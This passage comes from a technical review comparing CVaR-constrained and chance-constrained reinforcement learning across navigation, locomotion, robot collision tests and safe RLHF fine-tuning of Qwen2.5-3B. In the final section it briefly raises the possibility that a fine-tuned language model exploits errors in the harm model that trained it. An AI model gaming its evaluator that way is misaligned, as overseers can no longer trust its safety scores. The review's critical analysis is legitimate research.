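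### Stronger constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

- Thirteen runs used a network that predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and penalised or avoided the states where it predicted one.
- Four runs added the remaining budget to the state and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
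- Twelve runs set the multiplier λ from the tail of recent episode costs.
- Nine runs used a quantile critic to estimate the tail cost of each action.

In all four groups, return collapsed before CVaR came within budget. On PointGoal1, return approached zero as the penalties grew, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, return was near zero at every setting, and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

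One possible reason is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go. Another is that a cautious learner never discovers the safe way to do the task. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the second problem in a small maze. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but occasionally a very high one, and a long path has a fixed cost. An agent trained with WCSAC, the CVaR method described earlier, took neither path, although the long one met the CVaR limit. The researchers think the agent overestimated the long path's cost and so stopped exploring it. When they collected training data with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, the agent found the long path.

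Tetteh and Fleming adapted this method, but it still failed on all four navigation tasks they tried. On PointPush1, its mean cost was 20 and its CVaR was 204, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), by contrast, reports that agents under a CVaR limit had no violations on navigation tasks and earned more reward on a pushing task than an agent without a limit. The two sets of experiments differ in setup, so these results don't contradict the failures above, but they are a reason not to conclude that tail risk in navigation can't be controlled in general.

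### Locomotion

The adapted method did much better on four tasks in which a simulated robot runs and each step above a speed limit counts as 1 against the budget, which is again 25. Most figures are averages of three training runs.

| Task | Return, adapted method | CVaR, adapted method | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | CVaR, SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
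| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

The adapted method stayed within budget in every run on the first three tasks. On Walker2d, one run of five had a CVaR of 28.3, but ten tail episodes are too few to reliably distinguish that from 25.

Keeping CVaR within budget did not require penalising the tail. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised the mean cost also stayed within budget in every run. So did SAC-Lagrangian with its mean limit lowered from 25 to 10 or 5, though only in single runs. A low enough mean limit must work, since a mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees that CVaR is within budget at ε = 0.1.

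The adapted method fixes λ in advance for each task and never adjusts it to the budget, so the unused budget reflects the size of the penalty. The near-zero tails in the table are therefore not evidence that CVaR is conservative.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a larger test of 200 episodes per policy, all the HalfCheetah episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return. This explanation is partly true by definition, since a CVaR within budget at ε = 0.1 already requires more than 90% of episodes to be within budget, but it adds the condition on reward. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two kinds of task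 could be responsible.

They tested the idea within navigation by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail mostly worsens with more hazards, but the result for two hazards breaks the pattern, and single runs can't settle the matter.

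The first two rows are more useful for comparing CVaR with a chance constraint, because both policies satisfy the chance constraint at ε = 0.1 on the sample but fail the CVaR limit. With one hazard, the ten episodes over budget had an average cost of 40.9, and the policy's reward is as high as any in the table. Someone who cares only about how often episodes go over budget would reject a good policy by imposing the CVaR limit. With two hazards, six episodes went over budget, but their average cost was at least 177, which the chance constraint does not measure. Neither policy is certain to satisfy the chance constraint on new episodes, because the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is about 16% for ten violations in 100 episodes and about 11.5% for six.

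### Violation rates at a 2% limit

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* measures how often policies exceed the budget, but not how large the costs in the tail are. Its method, Canary, replaces the chance constraint with the condition from Cantelli's inequality, which is stricter than the CVaR limit. At ε = 0.02, this condition requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. If costs were normal, the chance constraint would require 2.05 standard deviations and the CVaR limit 2.42.

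Canary's condition is easier to estimate. At ε = 0.02, a CVaR estimate from 100 episodes depends on the worst two, and a safe policy may produce no violations to count. Canary's mean and variance use every episode that has any cost. As ε shrinks, the relative variance of the CVaR estimate grows like 1/ε, while that of Canary's estimate depends on the share of episodes that have any cost. Canary therefore keeps its advantage as long as that share is well above ε.

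The experiments use three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with limited energy (EcoAnt), a robot that must avoid hazards (PointGoal) and an agent that crosses an icy grid (IcyLake). The comparison includes two CVaR methods, CPPO and CVaR-CPO, and a version of CPO that limits the violation probability directly. Each method had 30 training runs per task at ε = 0.02. The violation rates and returns are averages over the second half of training, and a run counts as safe if its average violation rate is at most 2%.

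| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO, probability limit | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO, probability limit | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
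| | CPO, probability limit | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

A policy that meets the CVaR limit at ε = 0.02 must go over budget in fewer than 2% of episodes. In four of the six CVaR rows, the average violation rate is well above 2%, so training did not enforce the limit. These returns therefore don't measure how much return a policy gives up to meet a CVaR limit. A CVaR limit guarantees the chance constraint only for policies that meet the limit.

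Canary often failed to satisfy its own condition too. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run missed it, with the mean typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the budget, respectively, instead of the required seven. The violation rate still stayed low because the condition is much stricter than the chance constraint, which left a margin for training error. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs met the condition.

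The same figures show why it is risky to assume that costs are normally distributed. Normally distributed costs with EcoAnt's mean and standard deviation would exceed the budget about once in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was two million times higher.

Canary's safety probably reduces its return somewhat, but the table can't show by how much. On EcoAnt, no other method was reliably safe. On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs, and the difference in return was within statistical error. IcyLake has the clearest difference, 0.67 against 0.93, but only about half of the CVaR-CPO runs there were safe. It would be fairer to adjust each method's internal ε until its actual violation rate was 2%, and then compare returns. That would also measure how conservative the CVaR limit is for learned policies.

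### Mean costs and collisions

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains policies with CVaR but evaluates them by mean cost. It tests them on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, using five training runs and 30 test episodes. The method's mean cost was within budget on all ten tasks and was the lowest of six methods on seven, including one tie. The mean was below 2.5, which is low enough to guarantee a sampled tail average within budget at ε = 0.1, on only three tasks. On PointGoal1 the mean was 16.9, so the tail average could be anywhere from 16.9 to 169.

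The results include neither violation rates nor tail averages, so we can't tell how conservative CVaR was. In a separate comparison of tail fractions from 0.2 to 1, smaller fractions lowered the mean cost during training without reducing return much. In a driving simulator where each collision or departure from the road costs 1, no method kept even its mean cost within the budget of 0.1 per episode.

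Results for the same algorithm also vary widely between studies. SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah has a mean cost of 7 in this paper and 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, so a ranking from one set of experiments may not hold in another.

He and colleagues measured collisions. A simulated wheeled robot crosses a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles, and each step within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. A collision ends the episode. They trained their CVaR method with ε = 0.1 and a cost budget of 10. They trained each method five times and used ten fixed routes.

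The policies were also checked after training. For each state the robot visited, the check computed bounds on the actions the policy could choose if every sensor reading were wrong by up to 0.01. It then simulated nine actions from this range, and the state passed if none led to a collision. The bounds are guaranteed, but a state could pass even if an untested action in the range would cause a collision.

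| Method | Limit on cost | Collisions | Mean cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | None | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Mean | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| He and colleagues' method | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

They conclude that CVaR training gives policies larger safety margins. The table supports this for their own method but not for CVaR methods in general. The other two CVaR methods had more collisions than RCPO, which limits the mean, and fewer of their states passed than TD3's, which has no limit. With 50 test runs per evaluation, the gap between collision rates of 1.7% and 4.0% is about one collision.

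Collisions also rose from 1.7% to 12% when the tail fraction increased from 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller tail fraction may have reduced collisions only by making the penalty heavier, rather than through CVaR itself. The rule for λ compares the budget with the threshold t plus the mean cost, and a smaller tail fraction raises t, which by itself raises λ.

In 500 trials with a physical robot, the collision rate rose to 8%. The share of states that passed the check was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation, so the check did not reveal the increase in collisions. The study measures frequency and mean cost but not the tail average, so it can't show whether the policies met the CVaR limit or how conservative that limit was.

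### Language models

In safe fine-tuning of language models, a response takes the place of an episode. One model, trained on human judgments, scores how helpful the response is, and another scores its harm. A standard method, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on mean harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced this limit with a required improvement over the original model, which they could concentrate on the most harmful responses with CVaR weights. (Some other work makes CVaR the objective instead of a limit, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.)

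The requirement differs slightly from a CVaR limit because it adds up the improvements across the tail and ignores any part that gets worse. It guarantees that CVaR falls by the required amount only if no part of the tail gets worse.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was fine-tuned three times with each method and tested on held-out prompts. The harm model rated 45% of the original model's responses unsafe, compared with 7% after Safe RLHF and 3% with the CVaR weights. The CVaR version also had lower average harm in the tail than Safe RLHF. However, it reduced mean harm only about 92% as much, and the helpfulness model rated its responses less helpful. A version that put the weight around a single quantile, as VaR does, did worse than Safe RLHF, with 12% of responses unsafe and large differences between runs.

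These ratings come from the same harm model that guided the training, so a policy may have learned to exploit its errors. Chittepu and colleagues also tested the policies on adversarial prompts from a separate benchmark, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the CVaR version's responses in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and rated the rest as ties. These rates varied by about seven percentage points between runs, so neither version has a clear advantage. The study measures both the frequency of harmful responses and the tail average, but it doesn't include a version that limits the probability of a harmful response. It therefore can't show how much helpfulness is lost by using the CVaR weights instead of a chance constraint.
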